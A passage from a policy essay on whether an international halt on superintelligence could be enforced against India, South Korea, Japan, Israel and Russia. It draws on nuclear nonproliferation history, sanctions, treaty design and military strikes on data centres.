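In 2008 Washington went further and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 45 countries that then coordinated nuclear export controls, to exempt India from its rules. The group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The exemption let India buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection.

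An Indian official who remembers how US sanctions faded after India's 1998 nuclear tests would expect sanctions over AI to fade within a decade too. India had another supplier in 1998, and one would be much harder to find during a halt that included China. But the United States also dropped its sanctions because it wanted India as a partner, largely against China, and it might still want that during a halt. Sanctions on India would hold only if both superpowers cared more about superintelligence than about their other dealings with India.

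Iran's experience would also make any holdout cautious about giving up its programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 and most UN sanctions ended, but in 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. The coalition would need to write the benefits into the agreement so that a new American president could not cancel them unilaterally.

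### Pressure on allies

Unlike India, South Korea gave way to pressure. In the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned him that he was risking the alliance and loans for nuclear power stations. He cancelled the French deal in January 1976. The threat worked because South Korea faced a hostile neighbour and had no other protector, and both are still true.

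Allies can still cheat on a small scale. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and the government said it had not known about the work, but inspectors had missed it. A South Korean laboratory could likewise train an unapproved model on a hundred chips without being noticed.

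Israel deceived its closest ally on a larger scale. American scientists visited its reactor at Dimona almost every year in the 1960s and found no proof of weapons work, because Israel had hidden the underground plant that separated plutonium. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons, and that Washington would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. If Israel joined a halt but kept a secret military cluster, a future American president might be tempted to settle for a similar arrangement, and China would have good reason to object.

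Japan decided against building a bomb without going through such a crisis. A secret study for the government in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could make a bomb but would gain little security from one, and it ratified the NPT in 1976. It has since built up about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium under inspection, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for roughly 5,500 bombs, using the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms each. People call a country latent when it could build a bomb but has decided not to.

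Any member with a large data centre could quickly break the halt. A Japanese government that changed its mind with 100,000 H100s available could cross the Strict Threshold within a day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, but they decided against this because the world would lose too much useful AI. They also mention safeguards that their draft does not adopt, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Such licences would be the best protection against a sudden defection by Japan or South Korea, but they would also let foreign governments turn off a member's AI, which sovereign AI is meant to prevent.

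### What changes when China joins

If the United States imposed an embargo alone, China would have the means and a motive to break it. Selling holdouts a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would give them 88,000 H100-equivalents a year, nearly twice the number of GPUs in India's national programme. This would leave China short of chips, but it might accept the shortage to gain influence.

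China's signature would matter most to Russia, which would lose its main chip supplier and face more pressure on the rest of its economy. Western governments have few trade sanctions left to impose on Russia, but China has in recent years bought nearly half of Russia's crude oil exports. China could damage the Russian budget more by cutting those purchases than the United States could with any new measure, though China would have to be very worried about superintelligence to try.

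A coalition of the United States and China would include the designers of nearly all advanced AI chips. Many of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, but American rules already apply to foreign factories that use American equipment. Beijing does not accept that Taiwan can sign treaties as a state, so Washington would probably have to control TSMC through export law and leave Taiwan out of the treaty's text.

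MIRI's argument that a halt can work without every country signing is much stronger if China is in the coalition. A holdout could still use what it owned when the halt began, but no friendly great power would replace its chips as they wore out.

China's membership would also make the agreement harder for India and Japan to accept. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, which has let China block India's application to join since 2016. Indian diplomats would notice that China would have a similar veto on MIRI's proposed Executive Council, which needs the consent of both founders for every inspection and amendment.

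### Sabotage and strikes

Article XII of the draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or about to start. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and the destruction of data centres. The acting state does not need the Council's approval first, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. Unless time is short, the state must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reason, its targets and when it will stop, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government.

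Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a holdout would not have made that promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many international lawyers accept the use of force to stop an imminent attack, but few would describe a training run as one. So the holdout would probably see the attack as an act of war, and much of the world might agree.

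Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think such threats could restrain states even without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to disable its project. The paper describes an escalation from spying to covert tampering, then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and then missiles. Training runs often fail on their own, so a saboteur could ruin one without leaving obvious evidence. Defence is difficult because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and burying one of the largest would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

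The argument for sabotage was developed with superpowers' enormous clusters in mind, and it applies unevenly to the five states. A cluster of the size Reliance or SDS AI plans would be an easy target because it would run on foreign chips and software at a known location. A government could put a thousand chips running a stolen model in a basement at moderate cost, and those would be harder to target. Sabotage would therefore be most useful against the projects that inspectors and satellites would find anyway.

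Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt, since armies want the hacking abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. The inspectors and threat of force that MIRI proposes would address part of this problem, but armies would still want those abilities, particularly in Israel and Russia, where war has made military AI a priority.

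The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by 2010, but Iran made its own centrifuges and soon had more than before. An AI holdout under embargo could not make its own GPUs, so any destroyed by sabotage would be much harder to replace.

Israel has twice bombed a reactor to stop a neighbour from getting nuclear weapons, with different results. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then employed thousands of people in secret uranium enrichment, and foreign governments discovered its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied that it was a reactor and did not rebuild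 it. Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of oil money, while Syria relied on foreign help. As a holdout, India would have far more engineers than Iraq had, but it would depend on foreign chips even more than Syria depended on North Korea.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, an attack that Yudkowsky and Soares cite on the If Anyone Builds It website as a precedent for enforcing a ban. The attack is also a warning, because afterwards the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A model's weights are much easier to save, since somebody could send a copy abroad before an attack. Bombing a data centre would remove the holdout's means of training its next model, but the holdout would still have its latest one.

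A United States–China coalition could stop South Korea or Japan without bombing them, because the United States has troops in both and an embargo would ruin either country long before it could build a superintelligence. The coalition also would not need to bomb a Google-run hub in India, at least until the Indian government seized it, because Google could shut down the chips itself.

### Would nuclear weapons protect a holdout?

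Governments have bombed reactors and enrichment plants only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but did not attack before China's first test in 1964. It also considered striking North Korea in 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs, but held back partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. A government that read this history would conclude that having a bomb also deters attacks on its other projects.

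Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Ukraine's drones hit Russian data centres in October 2026, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, and India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025. None of the attacked states responded with a nuclear weapon. In each case the attack was limited, and the government could expect to survive it. A coalition that destroyed one data centre, explained why and then stopped would be relying on the same restraint.

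Nuclear weapons would protect Russia, India and Israel to different degrees. India has around 180 warheads and missiles that can reach all of China, but none known to reach the United States. It has also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so a conventional strike on a data centre should not provoke nuclear retaliation. China would still be very reluctant to rely on that pledge. An American attack would carry less nuclear risk but would do enormous political damage. Israel has perhaps 90 warheads and would be more likely to use its influence in Washington than to threaten anyone with them.

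Russia has more than 4,000 warheads and can reach any member of the coalition. Since November 2024 its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. It also has a veto in the Security Council, so the appeal the draft asks members to make there would fail. Threatening Russia with military force would therefore be nearly useless, unless a Russian project looked so close to superintelligence that waiting seemed worse than attacking.

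*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, to provide a decisive military advantage, a superintelligence would have to undermine other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American project would then look like a threat to the survival of Russia and China, and either might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. By the same reasoning, the United States and China might take that risk if a Russian project were close to success. They would have to believe that it was close, though, and Russia's limited computing power would make that hard.

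The argument also gives Moscow a strong motive to support a halt. Russia's nuclear arsenal is the main reason other governments still treat it as a great power, and an American or Chinese superintelligence is one of the few things that could make that arsenal worthless. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and builds it only if it expects others to. A Russian government that accepted this would want inspections in the United States and China at least as much as Americans want them in Russia.

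Russia is therefore the hardest of the five to attack, but probably not the hardest to bring in, provided China has already joined. It depends on Chinese chips, and its AI industry is weak, so it would give up little by halting. India would be harder to bring in. It has nuclear weapons, idle GPUs and many engineers abroad, it objects to unequal treaties on principle, and it has outlasted sanctions before.

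### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The world could tolerate failing to stop some past holdouts. Governments disliked India's nuclear bomb, punished India for a few years and then adjusted to it. A coalition could not adjust to a superintelligence if a single one could be fatal.

Suppose enforcement had a 95% chance of keeping each of the five states from a serious superintelligence project, and the five outcomes were independent. Its chance of succeeding with all five would be 0.95^5, or about 77%. That would be a very good result for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would leave a 23% chance that at least one state had a serious project. That state would still have to build a superintelligence, which may be beyond any of the five, so the risk of catastrophe would be much smaller than 23%.

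The coalition would also have less time to act than it would against a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme usually takes many years and leaves traces such as reactors and enrichment plants, so sanctions have time to work. A government that seized a working data centre could begin a large training run within weeks.

In some ways, a halt on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so a chip embargo becomes more effective over time unless the holdout's methods improve too quickly. A nuclear weapon is also useful to its owner, because it deters enemies and remains under the owner's control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would be of no use to its maker. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia,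 Germany, Japan and Britain announcing together that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They think even a leader who disagreed about the danger would not want to test such a coalition. That seems right for four of the five states, but the argument is less convincing if Russia is the one that disagrees, because they list it as an enforcer.

### What middle powers might want instead

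Besides joining a halt or defying it, middle powers could form a coalition of their own. Its advocates argue that a middle power can't win the race to superintelligence and can't stop a superpower alone. Without a ban, it must therefore ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a great war on the way and then chooses to respect its smaller ally. The coalition would instead begin with trade restrictions on non-members and increase the penalties until they reached full economic isolation.

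Of the five countries, only South Korea and Japan could give a supplier coalition real power, through their memory chips and chipmaking tools. They are also the only two that rely on American troops, so they would be among the last to impose an embargo on the United States. The proposal is more useful if Washington and Beijing are already half willing to accept a ban, because pressure from suppliers could then help persuade them.

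Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, give nearly the opposite advice. They want middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and think these countries could even lead. India's IT ministry, Israel's AI directorate and Japan's cabinet already think this way. Adoption would continue under a halt, since members could keep using existing models, and a country that was good at it would lose less than one that had bet on building the next model. But the strategy assumes that frontier companies keep improving the models others adapt. Under a halt that improvement would stop, and countries could only get better at using existing models.

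In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that governments that fail to see what is coming could make mistakes that leave them dependent on America's adversaries or give them reasons to hinder AI progress worldwide. He regards hindering progress as a bad outcome, while advocates of a middle-power ban would call it success. The two sides disagree mostly about whether further progress would be safe, and their advice to Seoul or Delhi follows from that.

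Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that states seek more control over their AI by specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries or hedging among suppliers. Japan and South Korea have specialised, and Israel has mostly aligned. India hedges, as its membership of both BRICS and Pax Silica shows. A joint halt would make hedging much less useful, because the United States and China would be enforcing the same rules. India would lose more from that than the others, which is another reason to expect it to resist.

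Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, advises middle powers against building frontier models because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It recommends that they invest in factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and that those with nuclear weapons keep an arsenal that could survive a first strike, so that they have something to bargain with when superintelligence arrives. This advice would suit a government that expected no halt, and the government would keep all of these assets if a halt happened.

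### The objection that a halt freezes everyone else in second place

A halt would leave the United States and China with the best models and, between them, more than 80% of the world's AI compute. Mithun MK, who supports a temporary pause, fears that it would preserve the existing hierarchy. An Indian or South Korean minister could reasonably ask why the countries that created the danger should keep the advantage they gained by creating it.

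The NPT makes the objection harder to dismiss. It recognised five nuclear states and asked the others not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. A state that heard a similar promise about AI would have grounds to doubt it.

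MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one important respect, because its ban on superintelligence binds the United States and China too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. The training limits are also the same for everyone. Because anyone can download open-weight models, a country that began with nothing would stay less than a year behind the frontier, at least in the abilities that benchmarks measure.

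A middle power would also have to compare the halt with what would happen without one. If the race continued, India or Israel would fall further behind each year unless it could expand as fast as the leaders. If the race ended in a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, the countries that lost might have no independent foreign policy. This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it only persuades those who think superintelligence is possible fairly soon. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would see a halt only as a limit on its industry.

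Giving other members more power would help persuade sceptical governments. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website gives every member a vote in a yearly conference that elects ten of the fifteen council members. A majority of the council can order an inspection, so neither superpower could protect an ally by itself. Any member can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it. In MIRI's later draft, members other than the United States and China may only recommend amendments, which the two founders can adopt or ignore. The earlier treaty still allows quick action, because its director-general can tighten the limits at once in an emergency and the council then has thirty days to confirm the change.

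MIRI's draft leaves room to offer a holdout a seat on the Executive Council as a compromise. MIRI expects the Council to admit further states that have significant power or special influence over AI development. South Korea and Japan would qualify through their role in the chip industry and India through its size, while Russia could cite its arsenal. The Council decides by consensus, so each new member would gain a veto, and the founders would have to accept either majority votes or slower decisions.

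How the halt ends may matter even more to these countries than its rules. The draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end when researchers know how to make superintelligence safe and the world has set up a monitored project to build it. If that project belonged to the United States and China, the other countries' temporary second place would become permanent when the halt ended. A written guarantee that every member would share in the project's staffing, decisions and output would give India or South Korea a stronger reason to sign than any supply of chips.
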